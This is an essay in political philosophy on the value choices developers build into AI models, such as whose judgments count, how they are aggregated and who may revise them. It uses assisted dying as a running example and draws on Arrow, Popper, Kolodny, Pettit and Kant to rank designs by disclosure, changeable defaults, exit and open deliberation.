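# Reversibility, transparency and exit as grounds for ranking the value choices built into AI

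## What is a meta-level value choice, and why is none of them neutral?

An AI system's answer to a disputed moral question reflects decisions that someone made in training it. These decisions are of two kinds. An object-level value choice is a verdict on the moral question, such as whether assisted dying is permissible. A meta-level value choice concerns the process behind the verdict: whose judgments count, how to combine them when they conflict, and who may revise the result. A developer can leave the verdict to a survey or a panel, but doing so is itself a meta-level choice, so the developer cannot avoid making one.

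Suppose a developer must train a model to answer questions about assisted dying, on which informed people persistently disagree. In September 2026 the House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales end their lives (Pylas, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026). An almost identical bill had passed by 23 votes the year before. The government took no side. A cancer surgeon who sits in the Commons told colleagues that guesses about whether a patient has six months to live are wrong as often as right. American doctors' organisations are no more united. *US medical and surgical society position statements on physician-assisted suicide and euthanasia* covers 150 secular societies, of which only 12 had taken a formal position on either practice. Of those 12, five opposed physician-assisted suicide and four had taken a formal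 position of "studied neutrality" on it.

If a user asks the developer's model whether it would be wrong for a dying parent to seek such help, the model will give some response, even if only a refusal. The model's stance is the position its behaviour favours, whether stated or not.

### The choices a developer cannot avoid

Developers shape a model's stance largely by two methods. In one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences and score new answers, then train the first model to give answers that score well.

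The other method, Constitutional AI, starts from written principles. A model judges which answer fits the principles better, and these judgments replace human ratings as the training signal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions that both methods need someone to specify the rules the model must follow.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) named three decisions that have to go into that specification if an AI is to follow society's moral views: standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argued that designers must make all three at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out".

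In the assisted dying case, standing means choosing the raters. Hospice nurses, disabled people who fear pressure to die, terminally ill patients and members of the general public may all favour different answers. Measurement, which here means choosing the question raters are asked, is easier to overlook. A rater who opposes assisted dying might pick a permissive answer when asked which is more helpful and a prohibitive one when asked which is morally right.

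The method of aggregating raters' preferences can decide which answer wins, even when the preferences stay the same. Suppose 100 raters rank three draft answers: A defends assisted dying with safeguards, B opposes it, and C sets out both cases without taking a side. Forty-five raters rank them A, C, B, forty rank them B, C, A, and fifteen rank them C, B, A. If the developer counts only first choices, A wins with 45. If it drops the draft with the fewest first choices and holds a run-off, C is eliminated, its fifteen supporters switch to B, and B beats A by 55 to 45. If it compares the drafts two at a time, C wins, beating A by 55 to 45 and B by 60 to 40.

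No better counting method will remove the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking can meet three modest-looking conditions at once. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. The collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person's ranking may always prevail. A developer therefore has to give something up, and Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, treat the choice of what to give up as a moral one. They argue that combining people's judgments does not replace moral reasoning but "merely relocates it".

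A developer drawn to draft C still has to decide which views to include. The usual answer is "the reasonable ones", but philosophers disagree about what makes a view reasonable. On a strict standard in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, a view is reasonable only if its adherents would keep it as they learned more and thought harder. On a looser standard, it is enough that they would keep it given the evidence they have. The view of someone who opposes assisted dying because of a mistaken belief about how often relatives coerce patients could meet the looser standard but not the strict one, so the choice of standard determines whether the model's answer includes it.

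Another meta-level choice is who has the power to revise the model's stance. If the developer had tied its model to the majority in the Commons, the model's stance would have flipped between 2025 and 2026. If it had tied the model to enacted law, the stance would have stayed the same, because the unelected House of Lords, as Pylas noted, had effectively filibustered the bill that the Commons backed. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes from similar considerations that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, is mainly a problem of governance. One has to ask for whom a system is aligned, how far and by what standard, and how the people it affects can contest the answers.

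### The regress

Even a developer who tries to choose fairly among these rules needs a rule for doing so, and that rule itself rests on values.

Suppose the developer's first rule is that the model follows the majority of its raters. Someone objects that most of the raters have never sat with a dying patient, and proposes giving doctors more weight. To choose between these rules, the developer has to appeal to a value, either equality, which supports majority rule, or competence, which supports giving doctors more weight. So the developer adopts a second rule, to use whichever method people would agree to under fair conditions. Somebody then has to define "fair". If fair conditions give each person one voice and a right to refuse, the second rule suits people who think moral authority comes from individual agreement. Someone who thinks it comes from scripture or a long tradition has no reason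 yet to accept the result. A third rule for deciding what counts as fair would meet the same objection from somebody else.

The series can go on forever, loop or stop. It loops if a majority votes that majorities should decide, which will persuade only people who already accept majority rule. In practice, the developer has to release a model, so the series stops at some value for which the developer has no further rule.

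Waldron (1998) pointed out in *Neutrality, Political* that if a liberal state's principle of neutrality rests on commitments such as equality or individual autonomy, the principle cannot require neutrality about all values.

The developer can still give reasons for stopping where it does, and some stopping points are better justified than others. But it cannot give a reason that every party must accept regardless of what that party values.

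### Two senses of neutrality

Political philosophers have used "neutral" in at least two senses, and the regress affects them differently. They debate what a state may do about rival conceptions of the good, meaning people's ideas of what makes a life worth living. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) defines both senses. A state breaches neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy includes a judgment about the worth of a particular conception. It breaches neutrality of effects when a policy makes one conception more or less successful relative to some baseline and the state does nothing to offset this for the rivals.

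Almost nothing is neutral in effect. In Patten's example, even legal protection of basic liberties makes things harder for dull or unpopular ways of life, which would keep more of their members if the law stopped people from leaving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, similarly argue that no technology of scale is "value neutral", because anything in wide use makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. Draft C also has a lopsided effect, since a user who thought assisted dying was plainly wrong may come away thinking it is an open question.

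A single policy or model affects people unequally because it reaches all of them and they differ. This doesn't depend on the regress, which is a problem only for an ambitious form of neutrality of justification.

Patten distinguishes upstream from downstream neutrality. The regress rules out upstream neutrality, a master principle that constrains every other justification, so that the whole structure has to start from neutral ground. Downstream neutrality starts from values that are not claimed to be neutral and derives from them a reason not to take sides in certain disputes. Patten's own starting value is that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. A developer could similarly reason that people should make up their own minds about assisted dying, and so decide that the model will not argue for either side. The regress does not undermine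 this reasoning, because the developer never claimed that its starting point was neutral.

In this case, though, the starting value, respect for people's own decisions, is also one of the main arguments for legalising assisted dying. An opponent who believes that nobody may end a human life, even their own, could fairly suspect that a model built on that value favoured legalisation from the start. That suspicion goes a little too far, because letting people decide what to think about a law is different from letting them decide when to die, but the two ideas are closely related.

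Neutral reasons can also produce a one-sided result. Patten gives the example of a state that establishes the majority's religion only to strengthen the state's authority, without taking a view on whether the religion is true. Likewise, a developer might train its model to condemn assisted dying because that looked legally safer. The model's answers would then favor one side, even though the developer had made no judgment about how anyone should live or die.

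### The case that political neutrality in AI is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply these arguments to AI in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They use "political neutrality" to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they give theoretical and technical reasons to think that no system achieves it.

Three of the theoretical arguments against the possibility of neutrality hold up well. The ideal of neutrality already affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility, which is an example of the regress. The middle of the political spectrum is a position like any other. Inaction also tends to favour the stronger side. For example, a model that refuses to discuss assisted dying does nothing to challenge its current prohibition in England and Wales. Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can establish whether neutrality has succeeded,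 because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. This is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to have achieved neutrality, but it doesn't show that neutrality cannot exist.

Their technical grounds are that training data and human raters have biases, and that a model generates its answers partly at random, so even a model with no slant on average could give a slanted reply. Better methods might reduce both problems but would not affect the theoretical ones.

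Fisher and colleagues allow, in one of the alternative views they set out, that neutrality of justification may be possible for someone who accepts that it rests on specific values such as tolerance. This is very close to Patten's downstream neutrality, and it considerably narrows the claim in their title. Neutrality that rests on no values remains impossible, as does neutrality in effect.

They also borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and compare eight techniques for approximating it. Their own tests suggest that models differ in degree. They put 150 political opinion questions, each in 20 wordings, to several models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o set out a range of views in 99.3% of its replies, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without flagging it in about 21%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 in about 8%. These figures need some caution,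 because GPT-4o labelled all the replies, including its own, and two human checkers reached 75% agreement on a small sample. The researchers also chose which kind of reply to count as desirable, a choice they call subjective, so even measuring degrees of neutrality depends on a standard that somebody picked. Still, a model that argues one side of the assisted dying debate in every conversation is less neutral than one that rarely does, and it is hard to think of a sensible standard that would rank them the other way.

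### Fair processes instead of true principles

The best-known constructive proposal comes from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argued that the main task is to find principles that are acceptable from a wide range of reasonable points of view, rather than to find the true moral principles and encode them. Even if we became very confident in one moral theory, he argued, other people would still disagree with it. He suggested three places for developers to look. One is an overlapping consensus among the world's moral traditions, with human rights as the promising candidate. Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what moral views they will hold. The last is social choice, by which he meant formal methods of combining preferences,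 as well as voting and broad public deliberation, about which he was more hopeful.

Gabriel (2025) later argued in *A Matter of Principle* that the right target for alignment is whatever principles a fair process produces, because those who build AI systems owe a justification to the people the systems affect, who hold different beliefs about value.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but replies that it "moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process". Gabriel's three routes all illustrate the problem. Both camps on assisted dying can appeal to human rights, one to the right to life and the other to dignity or privacy, so a consensus that abstract leaves the developer's question open until somebody interprets it. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's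 version of the veil of ignorance seems to presuppose a liberal, individualistic idea of the good, in which the best anyone can wish for is to pursue their own path unimpeded. The outcome of voting depends heavily on how the votes are counted, as the example of the 100 raters above shows.

Gabriel could accept all of this, since he promises fairness and wide support rather than freedom from values. Moving the choice up a level may also help, because people who will never agree about assisted dying can sometimes agree about how to decide it. After the Commons vote, the bill's sponsor called the result heartbreaking but hoped for parliamentary approval another time, which suggests that the sponsor still accepted Parliament's authority to decide. Developers can hope for that kind of agreement, but they should check for it rather than assume it, because a model's users live under different parliaments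 or under none.

Even if every option open to the developer carries values, it may still be possible to rank the options. Karl Popper took a similar approach in political theory when he set aside the question of who should rule and asked how to limit the damage that bad rulers do. For AI, the suggestion is that a value choice may wrong people less if its makers disclose it, if those who live with it can change it or leave it for something else, or if it keeps later human deliberation open.

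## How can one unavoidable choice wrong people less than another?

Suppose two developers train their models to give draft C, the answer that sets out both cases on assisted dying without taking a side. One publishes the rule that selected the draft, lets users ask for a model that argues a single case, and reconsiders the rule every year. The other keeps its rule secret, fixes the answer for good, and signs contracts that make its model the only source of such advice in a region's hospices. A patient in one of those hospices learns the same things from the answer as the first developer's users do, and may well make the same decision. But only the patient could object that nobody explained where the answer came from and that there was nowhere else to ask.

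### Bad outcomes and wrongs

An outcome can be bad without anyone being wronged, as when a storm destroys a village. A person who has been wronged has a complaint, meaning a moral objection of their own to how someone has treated them. The philosopher Niko Kolodny bases an account of political morality on such complaints. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he argued that a social structure is objectionable only if some individual ultimately has an objection to it on their own behalf.

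In one of Kolodny's examples, the complaint does not depend on the outcome. A law announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people, although both punishments deter equally well. The difference gives white people no extra power, but Black people can still object to being held in lower regard under the law.

People can have a complaint even when nobody meant to harm them. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, mentions workers whose hard-earned skills become redundant because of a new technology. They can complain to the state, which can put things right. Similarly, a user might have a complaint about a model even if everyone who trained it meant well.

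The distinction matters for ranking because every stance on assisted dying disappoints somebody. If people could object only that a model does not share their view, every design would face that objection. Ranking designs by how much they wrong people requires complaints that vary with the design, and most of these will be about how the developer has used its position.

### Popper's change of question

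Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, argued that political theorists from Plato to Marx started from the wrong question, "who should rule?" Plato's answer was the best people, Marx's was the workers, and the usual democratic answer is the people as a whole. None of these answers is safe, because whoever holds power may use it badly. Even the people can vote for a dictatorship. Popper noted that the ancient Athenians understood this and could banish a leader purely as a precaution, without a trial or finding of guilt.

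Popper proposed asking instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. His earlier wording from 1945, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, adds the aim of stopping bad or incompetent rulers from "doing too much damage". So a majority must be able to vote the government out, and other institutions must balance its power while it is in office. The point was that a majority's mistakes need not last; Popper did not think majorities are always, or even usually, right. In *On the Theory of Democracy*, an essay for Der Spiegel (1987), he added that a government voters can dismiss also has a strong incentive to keep them content.

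"Whose values should the model follow?" resembles the question that Popper rejected. Most raters could be wrong about assisted dying, and so could doctors or people deliberating under fair conditions. Choosing among them starts the regress again. Popper instead assumes that the answer may be bad and plans for that. For a model, this means checking whether people can discover that its stance is bad, and get it changed or get away from it before it does much harm. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying both have reason to want these protections, since each side fears being stuck with the other's answer.

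The parallel is weak in a few places. Whoever writes the removal procedure must decide who votes, how often, and how large a majority they need. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Popper's theory avoids the question of who counts as "the people". Popper spends much of both essays arguing against proportional representation, because it lets a party lose its majority and still govern by finding a small partner. Someone who cares more about minorities having seats in parliament would design the procedure differently. A developer would have to decide whether its electorate includes only paying customers, everyone in the countries where it operates, or also patients whose doctors consult the model. These electorates might well vote differently on assisted dying.

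Popper does not end the regress, but he lowers the standard that a stopping point has to meet. A removal procedure only has to work well enough that bad decisions don't last, whereas an answer to "who should rule?" has to be right about whom to trust. People who distrust each other may find it easier to agree on the procedure.

Popper's approach is also incomplete. *Never Ask Who Should Rule*, a 1989 article on his political theory, notes that theories of sovereignty addressed two fundamental problems, political order and legitimacy. A developer that knows how to replace a model's stance still has to decide which stance to start with and justify choosing one at all. Popper also expected voters to judge a government after they had experienced its results. A user may never notice that a model has shifted their view of assisted dying, so a developer that borrows Popper's approach has to supply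 information that voters often get from experience.

### Complaints against inferiority

Popper was mostly concerned with damage, but he also thought that even a benevolent dictator would rob everyone else of their responsibility, which suggests that people can have a complaint about good rule. Kolodny (2024) offers a fuller explanation in *The Pecking Order*, a summary of a book with the same title, arguing that people have a distinct objection to ranking beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Without this objection, Kolodny thinks, fair shares of goods and rights against violence cannot fully explain why discrimination and corruption are wrong or why citizens should have an equal say.

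A hierarchy in this sense consists of unequal power, authority or regard, with slavery and caste as the extreme cases. Many unequal relations are harmless, which Kolodny explains by "tempering factors", features that make an inequality count less, or not at all, as a relation of inferiority. In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, a review of Kolodny's book, Sharp (2023) sorts these factors into two groups. Primary factors typically limit how far the inequality extends. Secondary factors apply to inequalities that people cannot or should not limit in that way, above all the power of the state.

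On Kolodny's account, only individual human beings can rank above or below one another, so a user is not inferior to a model or a company. The complaint has to concern the people who decide what the model will say. Kolodny says the same of the state, which is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". The people who decide what a model will say do not give users orders. But in the 2025 replies, Kolodny accepts that people have power over others when they have a greater opportunity to influence the shared material and symbolic frameworks in which people live. A widely used source of moral advice could plausibly be part of such a framework, which would give the people who shape that advice power over others.

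The primary factors give a developer a fairly good defence. An inequality matters less if it is *episodic*. Someone who asks a model one question about a dying parent is under the developer's influence for only a few minutes, but this isn't true of someone who has talked through every hard decision with it for years. An inequality also matters less if it is *limited in content*. A developer can shape what people read about assisted dying but cannot imprison them for disagreeing. This defence is stronger for a tool that only finds hospice places than for a general assistant, where the same few people also decide its stance on abortion and war. Finally, an inequality matters less if it is *escapable*. A user who can get an equally good answer elsewhere has a weaker complaint than a patient whose doctor relies on the model, because the patient never chose it.

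Another factor, which Kolodny calls *Egalitarian Relationship*, applies when two people who are unequal in one relation are equals in some other recognised one. A manager and a cleaner may have an equal vote in a national election. If a developer's staff and its users are citizens of one country, the users can vote for a government that regulates the staff. Users abroad have no such vote, so when a model is used around the world, this factor helps only some of its users.

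*Least Discretion* is a secondary, more demanding factor. Wilson (2024), in a review also titled *The Pecking Order*, explains it as the requirement that officials exercise no more discretion than serves the reasons for having the office. A developer has good reason to use discretion to make its model accurate about the law and careful with suicidal users. These reasons don't cover a chief executive who makes the model favour one side of a parliamentary bill out of personal conviction. On this factor, the executive acts wrongly even if the conviction is correct, much as a corrupt official does by using an office for private ends.

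*Equal Influence* requires that people subject to someone's power have an equal opportunity to influence how it is used. The 100 raters in the earlier example have some influence over the model's answer, but its other users have none, and even the raters have no say in how the developer counts their rankings. In Kolodny's account of democracy, as Wilson sets it out, citizens must be able to decide who holds office, constrain or overrule officials' decisions, and issue directives that officials follow. A developer could set up a users' panel and still give users none of these powers, if it chose the members itself and was free to ignore the panel.

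Someone who sells a chat product in a competitive market may therefore do well on brevity, limits and escape but badly on discretion and influence. How much that matters depends on whether people who can leave also need a say, which is the subject of one of the objections below.

### Domination

Philip Pettit thinks one agent wrongs another by dominating them, which means having the power to interfere at will in their choices, whether or not the agent ever uses it. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions, but lets them say what they like at election time, still dominates them, because they speak only with the employer's permission. Buráň (2025), in *Was Karl Popper a Civic Republican?*, recalls Pettit's best-known example, Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora's adoring husband lets her do as she pleases, but nineteenth-century law allows him to stop her whenever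 he likes. Buráň finds a similar idea in Popper, who thought that even in a world of angelic people who never harm each other, the weak would need legal rights, because otherwise they would owe the strong gratitude for tolerating them.

Interference here means removing an option, replacing it with another (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A model that falsely told a patient that no hospice could control their pain would be interfering, but one that openly argued against assisted dying would not. So a developer whose model is honest today may still dominate its users if it could make the model mislead them tomorrow and nothing would stop it.

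Pettit adds that domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens a person's basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in their society, such as managing their own affairs. People need enough security in these choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Decisions about one's own medical care seem to qualify. The assisted dying debate is roughly about whether choosing the time of one's death also qualifies, so applying even this account requires taking some position on values.

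Kolodny objects that this makes domination inescapable. If others dominate someone merely by being able to interfere, then any group that could band together against a person already dominates that person, and such groups always exist. If citizens organise to keep the state in check, they become a new unchecked power.

Pettit replies that the objection conflates an existing agent's ability to interfere with someone and the mere possibility that such an agent will come into being. Only an existing agent with the power to interfere dominates anyone. Strangers who might unite are not yet such an agent if they have no joint plan and don't know that the others would support them. The customers in a café full of racists are such an agent if each knows that the rest would back them up in driving a newcomer out. Pettit compares the citizens who check the state to drivers who follow the rules of the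 road. Drivers can jointly avoid collisions because they share a plan for doing so, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

Kolodny thinks people's ignorance of their joint strength is a flimsy protection, since they may well discover that strength. Pettit grants that they may, and replies that domination would then be likely but would still not have begun. This reply is consistent but not very comforting, because a person surrounded by potential attackers has much to worry about either way. The dispute hardly matters for AI developers, because a developer is an organised agent that already exists and knows it can retrain its model. It therefore has the power to interfere on both Pettit's narrow reading and Kolodny's broad one.

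The two accounts differ on goodwill and secrecy. On Pettit's reading, inferiority in Kolodny's sense arises only when the inequality registers with people, that is, when the stronger party uses or welcomes the power or the weaker party shows fear or gratitude. A powerful person could then end the inferiority by declining to use or endorse the power, as a husband like Nora's could by regretting the law. Domination would continue until the law changed. Pettit also finds it unclear whether Kolodny's conditions on officials must bind them from outside or whether officials can choose to honour them. If a developer publishes a promise of even-handedness on assisted dying but can withdraw it overnight, the promise does little to reduce domination, even if the developer fully intends to keep it. Users who don't know about a stance may not feel like anyone's inferiors, but whoever has the power to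 set it can still dominate them.

Pettit's test for acceptable state power can also be adapted to developers. People who lose out from a decision should have good reason to think it was tough luck, rather than ill will or indifference towards them. Suppose the developer announces, before collecting any rankings, that it will compare the three drafts two at a time. If C then wins, the 45 raters who preferred A can see their loss as tough luck. But if the developer tries all three counting methods and keeps the one that produces the winner it likes, those raters can no longer see their loss that way, even though the model gives the same answer.

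### Which ground reduces which wrong

These accounts make it possible to connect each of the four grounds for ranking value choices with a wrong it is supposed to reduce.

Disclosure is meant to prevent manipulation, which means influencing people by misleading them or bypassing their judgment. If a model's answers favour legalisation and its users don't know, they may mistake one side's case for a neutral summary. Once they know, they can discount the answer or look for the other side's case. Pettit would class the deception as interference. Popper's approach also needs disclosure, because people can't remove a bad stance they haven't noticed.

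A default that users can change is meant to reduce paternalism, which is substituting your own judgment for another adult's for their own good. A developer might have its model steer every conversation about assisted dying towards counselling. A competent patient who has thought about it for months could reasonably find this insulting. If the patient can switch the steering off, the developer has made a suggestion and the patient still decides. Changeable defaults don't help people on whom others use the model, because they can't access the settings.

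Exit addresses subjection, the condition of living under a power one cannot escape. It is the clearest example of what Kolodny calls a tempering factor. Exit also limits domination, but only while alternatives exist and the developer cannot take them away. Pettit treats a state's power to keep its citizens from leaving as itself a form of domination. A developer that held on to records so that users could not move elsewhere would have a mild version of that power.

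Keeping deliberation open protects against foreclosure, in which some people settle a question so firmly that others cannot reopen it. Those with a complaint may be children or people not yet born. Suppose one model's stance on assisted dying became so entrenched that the next generation never seriously considered the alternative. Its members might be content, and even right, but they would not have had the responsibility that Popper thought even a benevolent dictator takes away.

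The grounds match the wrongs only loosely. Disclosure makes exit more effective, because a user who doesn't know about a model's stance has no reason to use an exit. But none of the grounds can replace all the others. The hospice patient gains something if the developer reveals how it chose its answer, but still has nowhere else to ask.

### Does a way out answer the complaint?

One objection is that tempering may make an unequal relation easier to bear without making it legitimate. *Equality efficiency and hierarchy in the workplace* similarly argues that egalitarians can have reason to tolerate a workplace hierarchy that remains unjustified. Equal Influence calls for people to have a say in how others use their power, and three of the four grounds don't give them one. A user who can read about a stance, switch it off or leave still has no part in deciding what it is. Only open deliberation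 comes close, but a debate can stay open for decades without its participants having any influence over a developer.

The workplace also shows how a weak exit can serve as an excuse. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls employers' rule over workers "private government", meaning arbitrary and unaccountable power. The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'* recounts her view that workers have practically no say over their conditions and that leaving is viable for only a small minority. An employer could truthfully tell the rest that they are legally free to leave, but that freedom would be of little use to them.

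The objection is partly right, since a developer that offers an exit should not conclude that its users have no complaint left. But ranking two designs means judging which gives people the weaker complaint, and a complaint can become weaker without disappearing.

Kolodny's own scheme also gives exit a larger role than the objection allows. The secondary factors, including Equal Influence, are for inequalities that people cannot adequately limit by primary means. The state needs them because it affects most of life and is almost impossible to escape. If a model's influence on someone is brief, narrow and easy to avoid, there may be little inferiority left for a vote to remedy. Few people think that a newspaper's readers must elect its editor. The hospice patient's position is much more like a citizen's, so the demand for a say remains strong in that case. A workable rule would be to give people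 more of a say when it is harder for them to leave.

Giving people a say is not a complete answer either. Sharp considers the objection that a bondsman who helps a million others choose their next master is still in servitude. Sharp takes the objection seriously but thinks it oversimplifies Kolodny, for whom Equal Influence works only alongside other conditions, such as regular elections and limits on discretion. Kolodny also leaves open whether a society without objectionable hierarchy has to be democratic. If it does not, a developer might in principle answer its users' complaints without giving them a vote, though it would need to meet the other conditions very well.

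### What if the imposed value is correct?

The other objection comes from moral realism, the view that moral questions have true answers that do not depend on what anyone believes. Suppose that assisted dying with safeguards is permissible, and a developer trains its model to give that answer and makes the setting impossible to change. A realist could argue that this wrongs no one, because people get a true answer and a later generation grows up with a true belief. Leaving the setting open would only have exposed them to the risk of error.

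This is a version of an old challenge to democracy, that wise people would rule better. The philosopher Estlund calls such rule "epistocracy". He thinks we should take seriously the possibility that the challenge has no answer, at least as a way of finding a better answer. An obvious response is that the case for democracy does not depend on good results at all.

Kolodny gives a response of that kind when discussing elected representatives. A representative who defies the will of the people may make the correct decision, and even the one they ought to make on balance, but the decision is not democratic. Similarly, the developer could be right about assisted dying, and its users could still object that it had no business deciding the matter for them permanently. The importance of getting the answer right may outweigh their complaint, but they would still have one. Nora's complaint, too, doesn't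 depend on her husband having bad judgment.

A realist need not accept this. Sharp points out that claims to have one's situation improved rest on familiar interests, such as living a flourishing life, but Kolodny does not say which human interest is protected by claims against inferiority. Someone who thinks hierarchy is bad only for its effects will see no wrong where the effects are good. Kolodny can answer that this person will struggle to explain other convictions, such as the objection to a discriminatory law that leaves everyone equally safe. That is a real difficulty, but a determined sceptic can respond by giving up those convictions.

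A better reply starts from the realist's own premise that moral truth does not depend on what anyone believes. If that is so, a developer can be completely confident and wrong. Suppose one developer is certain that assisted dying is permissible, another is equally certain that it is not, and both act on the principle that it is fine to impose a correct value irrevocably. At least one of them has locked in an error, and neither can tell from its own confidence which one it is. The realist's argument shows at most that a developer who *knew* the answer would wrong nobody. A real developer could be mistaken, so in choosing a rule it has to count the cases where it is wrong and people are left with a false answer they cannot correct.

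Some choices can still justifiably be permanent. Popper held that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government. A developer could similarly make the procedure for challenging the model's stance permanent. That might also be a mistake, but it would leave people able to correct the developer's other mistakes, which a permanent verdict on assisted dying would not.

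## Why would a disclosed stance wrong people less than a hidden one?

Some plans work only while the people they affect don't know about them. Suppose a developer is convinced that legal assisted dying would spare many people a bad death, and has noticed that readers resist advocacy once they recognise it. The developer secretly trains a model to give answers that look like draft C, with both cases set out, but put the case for legalisation a little more warmly. Disclosing this would ruin the plan, because users would start to discount the answers.

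### Kant's test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour whose position splits its territory. If the large state announced this principle, small states would unite against it, which Kant took as a sign that the principle was illegitimate. The developer's plan fails the test in the same way.

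Passing Kant's publicity test proves much less than failing it. Kant accepted that a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death, because nobody could stop him from carrying out the threat. The more power someone has, the more they can safely admit. A developer whose model is the only source of advice in a region's hospices could publish a one-sided rule about assisted dying and lose nothing by it.

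Some innocent secrets also fail the test. If the police announce the date of a raid on the mafia, they will arrest nobody, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. They could pass the test by stating their principle more generally, for instance that police may keep the dates of raids secret. But Kant gave no rule for how general a maxim should be, so the developer can do the same. "We shape answers in whatever way best serves our users" is safe to announce and broad enough to cover the hidden slant.

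The philosopher David Luban suggested fixing this by looking at why publicity would defeat the plan. The defeat counts against the plan only if people thwart it at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Mafiosi who flee an announced raid have no such grounds, but users who discount a slanted answer do, because they asked for a fair account and want to make up their own minds.

### Sidgwick's defence of secrecy

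The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, who judged actions by their effect on overall happiness, and he held that secrecy can sometimes make an action right. He thought that a rare lie might do good, but that if everyone came to see lying as permissible, the general feeling against it would weaken and the harm would be great. He concluded that utilitarians should not advertise the exceptions. Universal celibacy would also be a disaster, but he thought society could openly permit celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway. Sidgwick added that the view that secrecy can make an action right should itself stay fairly secret.

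The developer could make the same argument. If it admitted that its model leaned towards legalisation, patients might stop trusting the accurate information about pain relief that they need from the model. This worry has some basis, because people do misunderstand disclosures.

Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. An elite runs a society according to a theory that most of its members do not share and may never hear about. Williams objects partly to how the elite relates to everyone else, so good results do not fully answer him. Luban makes the more practical point that Sidgwick's argument needs leaders who are wiser than the people they lead. The fact that leaders are few, as the wise may be, does not show that they are wise. The same doubt applies to AI developers, whose hiring processes do not obviously select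 people with unusual insight into dying.

### Rawls's condition and its critics

John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. The people choosing the principles must assume that everyone will know them, and will know that everyone else knows them. Rawls also wanted people to be able to tell what the principles demand and to check, at least roughly, whether others comply. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, defends a similar requirement that moral rules in general must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others.

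Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes three versions of the condition and rejects them all. The weakest rules out any moral theory that could imply that nobody should believe it. A stricter version rules out any theory that could imply that even some people should not believe it. Rawls's version, the strictest, also requires that people be able to acknowledge the theory to one another. Eggleston argues that even the most plausible version begs the question against utilitarians and demands too much. Defining morality as something public does not help either, because a utilitarian could give up the word "moral" and keep the theory.

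In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) argues instead that a whole moral theory must face public scrutiny to be justified. On Cholbi's account, a theory that some people must not believe fails to justify to them the benefits and burdens it assigns.

Eggleston could be right without that justifying the developer's secrecy. The dispute is over whether a theory can be acceptable if some people ought not to believe it, whereas a user's complaint is about what the developer did to them. That complaint can stand even if legalisation is right.

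In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned Rawls's condition into a rule for conduct. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice appears to them, without removing options or much changing their incentives. Under their publicity principle, a government should not adopt a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens. They thought the principle a good guide for private organisations too. A model that mentions hospice care before assisted dying is nudging its users. The developer could probably defend that order in England, where hospice care is legal and assisted dying is not. The secretly warmer wording would be much harder to defend.

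This principle doesn't require anyone to announce each nudge, which makes it practical but also easy to abuse, because the developer judges for itself what it could defend and may imagine a very sympathetic audience. Luban advises making it more likely that policies will have to withstand real publicity, which means disclosing them.

### Three reasons for disclosure

People who favour disclosure often combine several reasons without distinguishing them. One is that disclosure respects people as reasoners. Someone who steers you secretly instead of giving you their reasons fails to treat you as able to assess those reasons, even if you end up with the view you would have reached anyway. Rawls's followers similarly argue that citizens have a strong interest in understanding and endorsing the political rules that constrain them. Critics such as Joseph Raz doubt that this interest is strong enough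 to justify keeping sound but controversial reasons out of politics.

Disclosure also lets people defend themselves against a slanted answer if they notice the disclosure and can correct for the slant. Experiments on labels and warnings can test whether people are able to do this.

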